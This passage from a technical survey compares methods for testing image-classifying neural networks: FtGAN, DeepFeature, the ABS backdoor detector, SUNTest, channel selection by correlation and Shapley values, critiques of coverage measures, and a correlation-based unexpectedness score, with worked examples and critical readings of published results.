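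The experiments covered eight combinations of network and dataset, using SVHN, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). With LeNet-1, a very small network, on MNIST, DeepFeature's top 5% of images had a fault detection rate of 84.4%. The rate was 61.8% for DeepGini, which selects the images about which the network's output probabilities are least certain, 22.6% for a method that maximised the number of active neurons, and 21.3% for random selection. DeepFeature had the highest rate in all eight combinations, with rates from 59.6% to 84.4%.

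These numbers depend partly on how weak the networks were. LeNet-1 was only 89.5% accurate on unaltered MNIST digits and LeNet-5 only 91.8%, whereas other researchers routinely train LeNet-5 to more than 98%. Huang and colleagues summarise their results inconsistently. They report an advantage of 49.32% over coverage-guided selection in the abstract, call that figure a maximum in the introduction, and give 49.97% as the average in the conclusion, so the individual rates are a better guide than either figure.

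Next, they retrained each network with the selected images added to its training data. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, a much larger network, adding DeepFeature's top 5% of images raised accuracy by 7.17 percentage points, compared with 2.12 for DeepGini's selection and 1.50 for a random one. The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. With LeNet-1 on MNIST, DeepFeature's images contained four times as many failures as a random selection but raised accuracy by 8.01 points, compared with 7.09 for the random selection, so retraining on almost any edited images would have produced most of the gain. The comparison also measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the maps that DeepFeature flagged became less vulnerable.

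DeepFeature does less well at finding different kinds of mistakes. Huang and colleagues define a fault type as a pair of true and predicted labels, such as a 9 read as a 7, which gives 90 possible types for ten classes. They measured how quickly each method covered the available types as it selected up to 20% of the images. DeepFeature led in six of the eight combinations of dataset and network. On Fashion-MNIST with a 20-layer residual network (ResNet-20), it scored 70.07, below random selection at 71.59. On SVHN with VGG-16, it scored 86.11, below DeepGini at 88.47. A method can therefore detect many faults by repeatedly selecting the same few confusions.

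Huang and colleagues attribute the good results to faults in feature maps rather than in individual neurons. They could have tested this by comparing the five most vulnerable maps with five chosen at random, but they varied only the number of vulnerable maps. At a selection rate of 20%, using five maps instead of one increased fault detection on MNIST with LeNet-1 from 56.15% to 62.10%, and using 25 had almost no further effect. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, one map did slightly better than five. Another possible explanation for the good results is that an image whose internal activations change a lot under a mild edit may be hard to classify, whichever maps are used to measure the change.

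The attack is also fast. In five minutes on LeNet-1 with MNIST, DeepFeature generated 41,196 images that the network misclassified, while three competing tools generated between 771 and 3,071. To compare the quality of the images, Huang and colleagues retrained the network on equal numbers from each tool. Accuracy reached 93.45% with DeepFeature's images and at most 92.88% with the others. Another tool's images gave a better result in two of the eight combinations, but one of these results, 96.77% on SVHN, may be a misprint, since every other tool stayed below 88%.

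### Setting a neuron's value directly

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) presents Artificial Brain Stimulation, a method for detecting backdoors. A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants so that a network gives a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain trigger, such as a yellow square, but behaves normally on all other images. The method begins without generating any images. It is named after a nineteenth-century technique in which researchers apply a current to neurons in a living brain and observe the response.

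ABS runs the network on an ordinary image and records the value of every neuron. It then picks one neuron, holds the other neurons in the same layer at their recorded values, and recomputes the rest of the network for many values of the chosen one. For each possible answer, this gives a curve of the network's score against the neuron's value, which Liu and colleagues call the neuron stimulation function.

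In a network with ReLU activations, these curves consist of straight segments. If the chosen neuron has value x, a neuron in the next layer has the value

```
relu( w × x + c )
```

where w is the weight of the connection and c combines the constant contributions of all the neurons that ABS holds still. With w = 2 and c = −40, for example, this value is zero until x reaches 20 and then rises by 2 for every unit of x. Each neuron can add one such bend, and later layers combine the bent lines and add further bends. The number of bends can grow as N^k for k layers of N neurons, and computing them all took hours on a large network.

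Liu and colleagues therefore sample the curves. ABS starts at the neuron's recorded value and moves up and down until the slopes stop changing. Wherever three neighbouring samples do not lie on a straight line, it adds more samples between them. A narrow peak could still fall between the sampling points, so ABS uses slightly different points for each answer's curve. When it finds a bend in one curve, it examines the others more closely.

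To detect a backdoor, ABS looks for a neuron that can sharply raise the score of one answer for every starting image. It measures how far the neuron can lift each answer above its original score, and for each answer it keeps the smallest lift across all the images. The neuron's score is the highest of these results minus the second-highest. Suppose that a neuron lifts "airplane" by 8, 9 and 12 on three images, and that its smallest lift for every other answer is at most 3. Its score is at least 8 − 3 = 5. A neuron that lifts "airplane" by 12 and "bird" by 11 on every image scores only 1. It probably represents a feature that the two classes share, such as wings.

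This gives the tester exact control over the activation level, which neither FtGAN nor DeepFeature can offer. But the combination of values may be one that no image produces, in which case the network's behaviour has no practical consequence.

### From a stimulated neuron back to an image

For this reason ABS has a second stage. It takes the ten most suspicious neurons and searches for a trigger that produces the same effect through the input. The search adjusts a small patch and its position by following gradients, and it minimises the following cost:

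```
cost  =  w1 × (change in the layer's other neurons)  −  w2 × (value of the chosen neuron)
         +  w3 × (size of the patch)  −  w4 × (similarity to the original image)
```

The first two terms resemble FtGAN's channel intensity loss, except that ABS maximizes the neuron's activation instead of bringing it to a requested level.

Liu and colleagues expect this search to fail for most neurons of a healthy network, because the same parts of an image influence many neurons and no patch can change one alone. They argue that a backdoor creates a neuron that can change more independently, since the trigger must work on any image. Their measurements on a group of CIFAR-10 networks with backdoors support this. The best patches increased compromised neurons by up to 102 times their original value and other candidates by up to 7.6 times. The highest output score rose from about 10 to 113 for the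 compromised neurons and from about 9 to 18 for the other candidates.

Besides patches, ABS can search for a simple transformation of the whole image, which covers triggers such as the colour filters of a photo-sharing app. The green-hair fault that Choi and colleagues planted in face recognisers would be harder for ABS to reproduce, because neither a patch in a fixed place nor a filter over the whole image recolours only a person's hair, although a green patch might excite the same neuron. FtGAN can learn to change hair wherever it appears, but it has to be trained first.

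Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 networks with backdoors and 144 without, covering seven network designs and six datasets. They gave it one ordinary image for each class, using some of these images to construct a trigger and the rest to measure how often the trigger forced the chosen answer. For networks with backdoors, the success rate was usually between 90% and 100%. The lowest rate, 77%, came from a network that locates traffic signs in street scenes, but the best trigger for the version of that network without a backdoor succeeded only 5% of the time.

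These percentages are success rates of the reconstructed triggers, not the share of backdoors that ABS detected. Liu and colleagues report a detection rate above 90% in most cases. Detection depends on the gap in success rates between healthy and compromised networks, which was sometimes small. On CIFAR-10, triggers for some healthy networks succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 90% for some compromised networks, but only 2 of the 20 healthy networks of one design reached 80%, and most stayed below 65%.

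The false alarms are useful for studying natural defects. For two of the healthy CIFAR-10 networks, ABS constructed patches that resembled antlers and made the networks classify other pictures as deer. The networks had learned to rely on antlers without anyone planting that rule, because most deer in the training photographs have them. Whether this is a defect depends on how the network is used, since classifying anything with antlers as a deer would be right for most photographs of animals but wrong for a hat rack made of antlers.

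Using a neuron to guide the search also made the result depend less on chance. Neural Cleanse, an earlier detector, looks for a small patch that makes the network give a chosen answer, but ignores the network's internal neurons. Liu and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 network that classified any picture with a yellow rectangle as an airplane. Depending on the random starting point, it found a pattern close to the rectangle 60% of the time and a wing-like pattern the other 40%.

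ABS relies on the assumption that a single neuron can trigger the backdoor. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) re-ran the published code and found that this assumption rarely held. They also found that ABS missed working backdoors when 11% or less of the training images carried the trigger. Liu and colleagues had reported near-perfect results on a set of networks that included some trained with the trigger on 1% or 9% of images. However, they gave one figure for each group of three networks, and Qiu and colleagues could match it only by assuming that it described the best of the three.

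Using ABS on whole channels would raise a further problem, because ABS changes a single number and a channel's feature map contains many. To stimulate a channel to three times its normal intensity, a tester would have to decide where in the map to put the increase. The obvious choice is to multiply every value by three, but real images might raise the channel's values in only one corner. FtGAN avoids this problem because the target network computes the map from an actual image.

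### Starting from neurons that are active during mistakes

The methods so far need a way to choose which unit to examine. Guo, Tao and colleagues adapted one from ordinary debugging in *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (2025). If failing runs of a program often execute a certain line and successful runs rarely do, that line probably contains the bug. Their tool, SUNTest, treats neurons as the lines and misclassified training images as the failing runs.

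A line of code either runs or does not, but a neuron can take any value, so SUNTest needs a threshold above which a neuron counts as active. It sets a separate threshold for each neuron by dividing the neuron's range on the training images into 1,000 intervals and averaging the midpoints of the 100 most common ones. It then counts how often the neuron is active on correctly and on incorrectly classified images and converts the counts into a suspiciousness score. One of the three formulas that Guo and colleagues tried, Ochiai's, is

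```
suspiciousness  =  F / √( all misclassified images × all images on which the neuron is active )
```

where F is the number of misclassified images on which the neuron is active. Suppose that the network misclassifies 100 images and a neuron is active on 80 of them. If the neuron is active on 400 images in total, its score is 80 / √(100 × 400) = 0.4. If it is active on 6,400 images, the score falls to 0.1, since it was active during the mistakes mainly because it is active most of the time.

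To check whether the suspicious neurons matter, Guo and colleagues reversed the sign of the weights of the top 10% in eight networks and measured the error rate again. They used test sets in which 20% to 100% of the images were adversarial examples. The error rate fell by 2.90 percentage points on average. On the sets with only 20% adversarial examples, which are closest to normal use, it fell for six networks and rose for two. Reversing 60% of the neurons raised the error rate on those sets above 70% for seven of the eight networks. The suspicious neurons evidently also contribute to correct answers, so a high score is weak evidence that a neuron is faulty.

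SUNTest then edits images to raise the outputs of the suspicious neurons. It applies an edit, such as a rotation, a blur, a change of brightness or added noise, to the seed. If the network's answer changes, the program saves the image as a failure. Otherwise it keeps the edited image as the new starting point only if a fitness score has improved. This score is the summed output of a random 80% of the suspicious neurons, plus a term that favours images unlike the failures already found. The program increasingly picks edits that have improved the score and produced new fault types. It stops after five rounds per seed, because further edits could change what the picture shows.

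This method has the least control over individual units of those described here. It raises the activation of 10% of the neurons in the second-to-last fully connected layer, between 12 and 51 neurons, as a group. It sets no target level, and one very active neuron can account for most of the total. If the network fails, the tester learns that an image with a high total can cause a mistake but not which neuron was responsible. The diversity term has a similar weakness. As published, it compares the summed output of all neurons in the layer, so two images that excite entirely different neurons count as identical if their sums match.

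SUNTest is nevertheless effective at producing failures. It produced an average of 632.9 misclassified images on a LeNet-5 trained on MNIST, from 200 seeds and five rounds each, which allow at most 1,000 images. DLFuzz, a tool that follows gradients to activate more neurons, produced 551.1. Across the eight networks, SUNTest produced an average of 17.7% more misclassified images and 22.0% more distinct fault types than DLFuzz. On one CIFAR-10 network, however, it produced 833.9 misclassified images to DLFuzz's 943.8. DLFuzz also produced 130 more failures on average when the seeds were images the network was already uncertain about, though SUNTest still found more fault types.

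Counting failures assumes that the seed's label is still correct for each edited image. This is usually reasonable after a small rotation, but less so after several rounds of blur and noise. Guo and colleagues also ran a version of SUNTest with randomly chosen neurons and concluded that the suspicious neurons contribute to its success.

### Searching with a ready-made image generator

A tester can search over the inputs of an existing generator instead of training a new one for each channel. DiffExplainer (2024) optimises the text prompts of a diffusion model, a generator that gradually turns noise into a picture. Detect (2026) perturbs separate attributes in a generator's latent space, the space of numerical codes from which it builds images. This should keep the pictures more natural than changing pixels freely would, but, as with FtGAN, the search can reach only images that the generator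 can produce.

### Comparing the methods

DeepFeature and SUNTest suit a developer who wants many failures for retraining and does not need to understand each one. ABS needs the fewest images for a suspected backdoor, provided that one neuron can trigger the fault. FtGAN takes the longest to set up, but it is the only one of the four that shows a picture changing gradually as one channel moves towards a requested level. A tester could also stimulate channels directly, as ABS does with neurons, and then train FtGAN only for the channels that change the network's answer.

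| Method | What it changes | Control over the activation level | Appearance of the test images | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FtGAN (Choi and colleagues) | A seed image, through a generator trained for one channel | Requested level, usually 0.33 to 3 times the seed's intensity | Visible edits such as hair colour, sometimes unexplained patterns | Channel intensity follows the request |
| DeepFeature (Huang and colleagues) | Individual pixels, along the gradient of one feature map | None; any change in the map counts | Almost identical to the seed, with faint noise | 84.4% of selected images misclassified, against 21.3% at random (MNIST, LeNet-1) |
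| ABS (Liu and colleagues) | One neuron's value, then a patch or filter on the image | Exact inside the network; as high as possible through the image | Ordinary image with a patch or colour filter | Reconstructed triggers succeed 77% to 100% of the time in networks with backdoors |
| SUNTest (Guo and colleagues) | Whole images, through rotation, blur, noise and similar edits | None for single neurons; raises the total of a group | Recognisable but altered photographs or digits | 17.7% more misclassified images than DLFuzz on average |

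## Choosing a small set of channels to test

FtGAN takes up to an hour of training per channel, which is too slow to test every channel in a large network. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) counts 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier. At an hour each, training a generator for every filter would take nearly two years on a single graphics card. At 2,000 test images per channel, the tester would also have to score more than 34 million images. Choi and colleagues therefore test a small set of representative channels and use correlations to extend the test to the rest.

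For one network, a ResNet-50 face recogniser, they narrowed the choice before doing any calculation. They considered only channels with 3×3 filters, because designers use 1×1 filters mainly to change the number of channels. This shortcut could miss faults, because a 1×1 filter computes a new weighted mixture of all the incoming channels, and a fault could arise there as easily as anywhere else.

### Covering every channel by correlation

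The selection starts by running the target network on a set of images and recording the intensity of every convolutional channel. For each pair of channels, a program then computes the Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that the two intensities lie on a rising straight line, −1 that they lie on a falling one, and 0 that they have no linear relation. The tester chooses a threshold θ. A channel counts as indirectly tested if its correlation with some selected channel is at least θ. The task is to find the smallest set S that covers the whole network in this sense:

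```
minimise |S|   subject to, for every channel c:
               max over s in S of corr(s, c)  ≥  θ
```

Selected channels meet the condition automatically, since every channel has a correlation of 1 with itself.

Choi and colleagues write that they want high correlations, "either positive or negative", but their formula takes the maximum of the signed values. Two channels with a correlation of −0.9 are almost mirror images, and lowering one should raise the other, yet under the formula neither can represent the other. Using the absolute value of the correlation would fix this, and the smallest set would either shrink or stay the same size.

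Let δ(c) be the set of channels whose correlation with c is at least θ, including c itself. Any of these channels could stand in for c, so S must contain at least one member of every δ(c). Choi and colleagues therefore treat finding the smallest S as a minimal hitting set problem. Because correlation is symmetric, δ(c) is also the set of channels that c would cover if the tester selected it. The task is therefore equivalent to the set cover problem, which here means covering the network with as few of these sets as possible. No known method solves every large case of either problem in a practical amount of time, so Choi and colleagues use an approximation.

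### The greedy algorithm and its printed form

The standard greedy algorithm for set cover repeatedly selects the channel that covers the most channels not yet covered. For n channels, the set it selects is at most ln(n) + 1 times the size of the smallest possible set. For 1,000 channels, that factor is about 7.9.

If k channels are enough to cover the network, then at any stage those k channels together cover everything still uncovered, so at least one of them covers at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice covers at least as much, so each step reduces the uncovered part to at most (1 − 1/k) of its previous size. After k × ln(n) steps, fewer than one channel remains uncovered, which means none. Rounding up to a whole number adds at most one step.

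The algorithm that Choi and colleagues print differs from this in two ways:

```
repeat until every channel is covered:
    among the channels not yet covered, select the c
        whose δ(c) contains the FEWEST uncovered channels
    mark every channel in δ(c) as covered
```

It takes the minimum, whereas greedy covering takes the maximum, and it never selects a channel that an earlier choice already covers. Both differences matter in, for example, a made-up network of 22 channels with θ = 0.4. Channels A and B have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and with ten partners each, and they share no partners. All other correlations are 0.25 or less. A and B together cover the whole network, so two channels suffice.

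| Rule | Channels selected | Size of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the most; any channel is eligible | A, B | 2 |
| Cover the most; only uncovered channels are eligible | A, then B's ten partners | 11 |
| Cover the fewest; only uncovered channels are eligible (as printed) | A's ten partners and B's ten partners | 20 |

The printed rule first selects one of the twenty partners, because each would cover only two channels, while A and B would each cover twelve. If it selects a partner of A, then A is covered and no longer eligible, and A's nine other partners now cover only themselves. The rule selects them one by one and then does the same on B's side. Changing the minimum to a maximum is not enough to repair the algorithm. Selecting A covers B and makes it ineligible, so B's ten partners must each be selected. The resulting set of 11 channels exceeds the guaranteed ceiling for this network,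 which is 2 × (ln 22 + 1), or about 8. The proof fails because the rule may exclude the channel that would cover a large part of the remainder.

The minimum is probably a misprint, since the guarantee that Choi and colleagues cite applies to the version that uses the maximum. The printed rule still produces a set that covers every channel. Choosing only uncovered channels also keeps the correlation between any two selected channels below θ, so the tester does not train generators for near-duplicates. Anyone who reuses the method should still check which rule the code applies.

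The order of selection also matters if the program stops early. Choi and colleagues selected 20, 40 or 60 channels in their experiments with planted defects, and these round numbers suggest that they fixed the size of the set in advance. The standard greedy rule selects well-connected channels first and isolated ones last. If the made-up network had a 23rd channel that correlated with no other, a complete cover would have to include it, but a tester who stopped after two channels would never test it. A channel that responds to something rare, such as green hair, could well be isolated like this. The rule as printed, apparently a misprint, would select isolated channels first, so it might help to find this kind of fault.

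### Whether correlated channels are tested too

Indirect testing works only if the correlated channels also rise when FtGAN raises the selected one. At the correlation thresholds that Choi and colleagues tried, from 0.2 to 0.5, the expected rise is small. If the linear relation between two channels holds, a correlation of 0.4 means that the second channel rises by 0.4 of its standard deviation for each standard deviation that the first rises. Driving the first channel five standard deviations above its average would then raise the second by only two, which is a mild test because some ordinary images probably reach that level.

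FtGAN's training makes the movement even smaller, because the channel intensity loss trains the generator to hold still the channels whose movement the selection method relies on. Choi and colleagues saw correlated channels move in a check on one seed image, but they looked at the five and ten channels most strongly correlated with the chosen one. Those correlations may be far above 0.4, so the check does not show that a channel near the threshold moves at all.

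The conflict does not arise for channels in other layers, because the loss does not include them and the selection uses correlations between all convolutional channels. In the classifier that labels swollen digits as "0", all 20 selected channels came from the second, third and fourth of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, so any indirect test of the first and fifth layers depended on correlations across layers.

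Another difficulty is that the correlations are measured on real images and may not hold on generated ones. Testers look for images on which the usual correlations fail. On those images, the selected channel no longer represents the channels it was correlated with, and these are the images on which the tester has reason to suspect a fault.

A tester can check the premise with little effort by listing the channels that stayed within their normal range on every generated image, and then train more FtGAN instances for those channels.

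### Channel boundary coverage

Choi and colleagues measure something close to this with channel boundary coverage, the measure on which TensorFuzz stayed below 35%:

```
                               channels that some test image pushes
                               above their training maximum
channel boundary coverage  =  --------------------------------------
                               all channels
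```

If a channel's highest intensity on the training data is 100, a test image with intensity 101 covers it, and so does one with intensity 300.

The name of Choi and colleagues' measure comes from neuron boundary coverage, which counts neurons whose values leave their expected range in either direction. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, distinguish this from strong neuron activation coverage, which counts only values above the upper bound. Choi and colleagues' measure is a channel version of the latter. Lowering a channel to a third of its normal intensity is therefore not counted towards that channel's coverage, although lowering intensity is one of FtGAN's two purposes.

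Choi and colleagues tested the greedy selection on LeNet trained on SVHN and AlexNet trained on CelebA. They varied θ from 0.2 to 0.5, trained FtGAN for the selected channels and generated 2,000 images per channel. They compared this method with three baselines. The first used FtGAN on the same number of randomly selected channels. The other two were TensorFuzz and an iterative gradient attack, which changes pixels in small steps to make the network fail. Each produced the same number of images as FtGAN. The greedy selection had the highest coverage on both networks.

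The comparison with TensorFuzz and the gradient attack provides little evidence about which tests are better. The measure counts channels with unusually high intensity, and FtGAN is trained to reach up to three times a seed's intensity. Neither TensorFuzz nor the gradient attack is designed to raise the sum of a feature map. The measure also doesn't distinguish an image of meaningless noise from a natural face with green hair.

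Random selection is a fairer baseline because both sets of images come from FtGAN and only the choice of channels differs. The greedy set's advantage suggests that driving well-connected channels pushes more of the network past its usual limits, which gives some support to indirect testing. The support would be stronger if Choi and colleagues had reported the coverage of unselected channels separately, because the published measure also includes the selected channels, which FtGAN drives directly.

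Giving every method the same number of images was essential, since coverage grows with the number of images, even ordinary ones. If a tester drew as many new images as there were training images, from the same source, each channel's highest intensity would be equally likely to occur in either set, so about half the channels would count as covered. Small sets of ordinary images cover far less. In *DeepHunter* (2018), which presents a coverage-guided fuzzer, the initial seeds covered 0.1% of ResNet-20 on the two boundary measures for neurons. Fuzzing raised boundary coverage from 0.7% to 10.3% on one network and from 0.04% to 3.1% on another. Such measures are therefore hard to raise with a modest number of images, but that alone does not make them useful.

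### Critics of coverage

By analogy with ordinary software, tests with higher coverage should find more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined this assumption in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* for neuron coverage, the oldest of these measures. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within each layer, exceeds a threshold on the test images. They added a term to two standard adversarial attacks that rewards evenly spread activations within a layer, so that the attacks tried both to fool the network and to activate more neurons. They used these attacks to generate 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks that classify digits, classify photographs or steer a car.

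They then correlated neuron coverage with three qualities of the test suites: defect detection, defined as the share of images on which the attack succeeded; the naturalness of the images, according to two automatic scores; and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. They expected strong positive correlations, of 0.7 or more, if coverage was a good guide.

| Quality of the test suite | Strongly positive correlations, out of 64 | Negative correlations of any strength, out of 64 |
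|---|---|---|
| Defects detected | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 | 21 |

The table compares strong positive results with negative results of any strength, which makes the relation between neuron coverage and defect detection look worse than it is. About 23 of the 64 correlations with defect detection were positive, most of the 64 were weak or moderate, and only one was strongly negative. This suggests that neuron coverage has no dependable relation with defects found. The evidence on naturalness is more one-sided. Adding a term to increase coverage also lowered the average success rate of the attacks, from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight.

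Harel-Canada and colleagues warn mainly against making coverage the goal of test generation. They do not call coverage useless, and they stress that they found correlations, not causes. The defects they studied are successful adversarial attacks, so the study does not show whether coverage helps find a rule such as the one about green hair.

Neuron coverage differs from boundary coverage, since a neuron can exceed a threshold of 0.2 on ordinary images. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) is more relevant. It compares several coverage measures, including both boundary measures for neurons, with the number of faults that subsets of test images reveal, and concludes that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) cast doubt on the related idea that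 higher test coverage is associated with more robust networks.

Later work mostly agrees. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers and listed 19 empirical studies. In one study, neuron-based coverage had no significant correlation with the misclassification rate on natural images, and tests with high coverage succeeded largely because the generators made them adversarially. Another study used test suites of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples. Neuron-based measures did not track the number of errors, but surprise coverage, which compares activations with those on training images, did. This favours comparing a channel's computations with the training data over counting channels above a maximum.

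Some evidence supports using coverage. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed that coverage-driven methods uncover fewer defects than gradient attacks, but they also found that retraining networks on images from gradient attacks did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven methods had found. The two approaches seem to find different defects, so a tester who used only gradient attacks would miss some.

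*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) argues that a coverage criterion should model how the neurons in a layer vary together instead of treating each one alone. Its measure, Neural Coverage, adds up the absolute covariances between the neurons in each layer. Kim and colleagues object that this total can fall when a tester adds images. If a neuron takes the values 10 and −10 on two images, its variance is 100. Adding two images with values 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything that the smaller one did. To prevent such drops, Neural Coverage updates the total only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the images. In this example, it is 62.5 if the images with values 5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order reduced coverage by up to 10.42%.

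Channel boundary coverage avoids these problems because it never falls when a tester adds images, does not depend on their order, and cannot exceed 100%. Kim and colleagues also question judging coverage by the number of faults found. A test suite of only rare and difficult cases may reveal many faults while leaving most normal behaviour untested. On this view, coverage shows which parts of a network the tests have exercised, and a tester needs other evidence to decide whether those parts work. Choi and colleagues' coverage experiment shows that their images exercise many channels at unusual levels, but it includes no count of faults.

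### Selecting channels by importance

A tester could also start with the channels that contribute most to the network's performance. Ghorbani and Zou measure this contribution with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's reward fairly among its members. Suppose a network has two channels and is 90% accurate with both, 50% with only A, 30% with only B and 10% with neither. Adding A raises accuracy by 40 points if B is absent and by 60 if B is present, so A's Shapley value is the average, 50. B's value is the average of 20 and 40, or 30. The two values add up to 80, the full gain from 10% to 90%. This method accounts for channels that can replace or depend on one another, unlike a test that switches off one channel at a time in the complete network.

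To switch a channel off, Ghorbani and Zou fix its output at its average over a set of validation images. With n channels there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, so they estimate the values by sampling:

1. Put all the channels in a random order.
2. Switch them off one by one and record how much the performance changes each time.
3. Stop when performance falls below a set level, since the network no longer works and further changes tell the tester little.
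4. Repeat with new orders and average the changes for each channel, spending further samples only on channels that might or might not belong among the most important.

Stopping early and concentrating the samples each reduced the work by roughly a factor of ten.

The filters' Shapley values were very uneven. Switching off the ten most important filters in Inception-v3 lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and switching off twenty lowered it to 8%. Switching off twenty random filters made no difference. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, an earlier gradient-based measure of importance, about twice as many had to be switched off to do the same damage as the top thirty by Shapley value.

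Ghorbani and Zou's method can use any measure of performance in place of accuracy, which makes it useful for finding faults. They measured the accuracy of a network that classifies faces by gender, using a dataset with equal numbers of black and white women and men. Switching off the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. In Inception-v3, switching off the 16 filters that contributed most to an adversarial attack reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%. However, accuracy on normal images fell from 74% to 67%, and a new attack designed for the altered network could still succeed.

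In both cases, the experimenters already knew which failure they were looking for and had images that showed it. Without such images, importance is a poor guide to hidden faults. A channel that responds to green hair stays near its average on almost every validation image, so holding it at that average changes almost nothing, and its importance is close to zero. A tester who started with the most important channels would reach it last. Choi and colleagues' selection needs neither labels nor examples of failure, and if it runs until it has covered every channel, it must include the green-hair channel or one that correlates with it.

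*Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) applies Shapley values directly to testing. It calculates how much each neuron contributes to changes in the network's loss and labels those whose contribution exceeds a threshold "excitable". This emphasises neurons responsible for changed answers rather than those that support correct ones, much as DeepFeature's vulnerability scores favour feature maps that mild edits disturb. The ranking still depends on the images that produce the changes. If none of them has green hair, the channel behind the fault may rank as low as it does by accuracy.

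## Flagging computations unlike those on the training data

Choi and colleagues compare the network's computation on generated images with its computation on training images and express the difference as an unexpectedness score. They use this score to decide which generated images a tester should inspect first. They claim only that it helps to identify channels that behave oddly, not that it measures inconsistency accurately.

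### From canonical correlation to pairs of channels

The score is a substitute for canonical correlation analysis (CCA) that takes less computation. CCA is a statistical method for comparing two groups of variables. It finds a weighted sum of each group such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. This can reveal relations that no single pair of variables shows. Suppose that the intensity of channel A always equals the sum of the intensities of C and D, which vary independently and by equal amounts. A's correlation with either C or D alone is only 0.71, but its correlation with their sum is 1.

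Earlier researchers had applied CCA to residual networks and found that the correlations of hidden neurons with different classes were distinctly different. CCA is very expensive to compute, so Choi and colleagues use ordinary Pearson correlations between the intensities of two channels instead. For one tested channel and one class of image, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Run the target network on the training images labelled with that class and record the intensity of every channel in the tested channel's layer.
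2. Compute the correlation of every pair of channels and keep the 5% of pairs with the highest values.
3. Compute the correlations of the same pairs on the generated images of that class.
4. Add up the absolute differences.

```
unexpectedness score = sum over the kept pairs of
                       | correlation on training images − correlation on generated images |
```

A layer with 12 channels has 66 pairs, and 5% of them is about three. With made-up correlations, the score might come out like this:

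| Pair | Training images | Generated images | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| A and C | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| D and E | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Unexpectedness score | | | 0.60 |

A rise in correlation affects the score as much as a fall does. But if channels F and G have a correlation of 0.10 on training images and 0.90 on generated ones, the score stays at 0.60, because the pair is not among the top 5%. A channel for green hair may not correlate strongly with any other channel on ordinary faces, so a correlation that appears only when the hair turns green would not affect the score.

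### Correlations on real images

The score is useful only if correlations between channels reflect how the network processes a particular kind of image. To check this, Choi and colleagues trained AlexNet classifiers on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared the correlations over each whole dataset with those within a single class. On MNIST, the correlation between one pair of channels rose from 0.40 over the whole dataset to 0.95 within a class. On SVHN, the largest rise was from 0.41 to 0.76, and on CIFAR-100 it was from 0.41 to 0.71.

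Such pairs are uncommon. In the fourth convolutional layer, the difference exceeded 0.2 for about a thousand pairs on MNIST and about a hundred on each of the other datasets. If the layer has its usual 384 channels, there are 73,536 pairs, so these counts are about 1.4% and 0.14% of the total.

Choi and colleagues then asked whether similar images have similar correlations. They split each class of digits into a normal group and a distorted group, whose strokes were fractured in one experiment and swollen in another, and measured the distance between the groups' strongest correlations. Normal and distorted versions of the same digit were much closer than groups from different digits. They also trained a network on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five of the dataset's 100 classes. In 18 superclasses, the member classes were closer to one another than to classes in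 other superclasses. In the other two they were slightly further apart, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the variety of the images. One of these two, large natural outdoor scenes, includes clouds, forests and the sea.

These results support using correlations as a rough signature of a class. They do not test the score as the method uses it, because none of the images came from FtGAN or were made to drive a channel to an unusual level. A check on one of the faulty digit classifiers would have been more informative. In the network that labels swollen digits as "0", a swollen 2 should have correlations closer to those of a 0 than to those of a normal 2, at least in the later layers.

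In a further check, which used generated images, Choi and colleagues compared the scores of eight channels in the network that detects facial attributes. The three channels that changed hair colour, face colour or a mask-like pattern had high scores, and their images produced odd errors. For example, when the face-colour channel made pale faces pinkish, the network stopped classifying some young people as young. The age channel had a lower score, and its changed answers were easier to defend, since the network's classification of a person's sex changed only for faces that looked gender-neutral. The four channels with no recognisable attribute also had low scores, but Choi and colleagues mainly examined the recognisable channels, so they might have missed faults in the others. Judging the images without knowing the scores would have been a stronger test, but they do not report doing so.

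### Raw and normalised rankings

Layers with more channels have more pairs and so tend to have higher total scores. Choi and colleagues therefore publish a raw and a normalised score for the 20 channels they tested in the swollen-digit network. These are the six channels that reach the top five on either list:

| Layer and channel | Raw score | Raw rank | Normalised score | Normalised rank | Raw ÷ normalised |
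|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, channel 359 | 98.757 | 3 | 0.0605 | 1 | 1,632 |
| Layer 3, channel 157 | 84.358 | 4 | 0.0517 | 2 | 1,632 |
| Layer 4, channel 78 | 183.642 | 1 | 0.0500 | 3 | 3,673 |
| Layer 4, channel 234 | 100.986 | 2 | 0.0275 | 4 | 3,672 |
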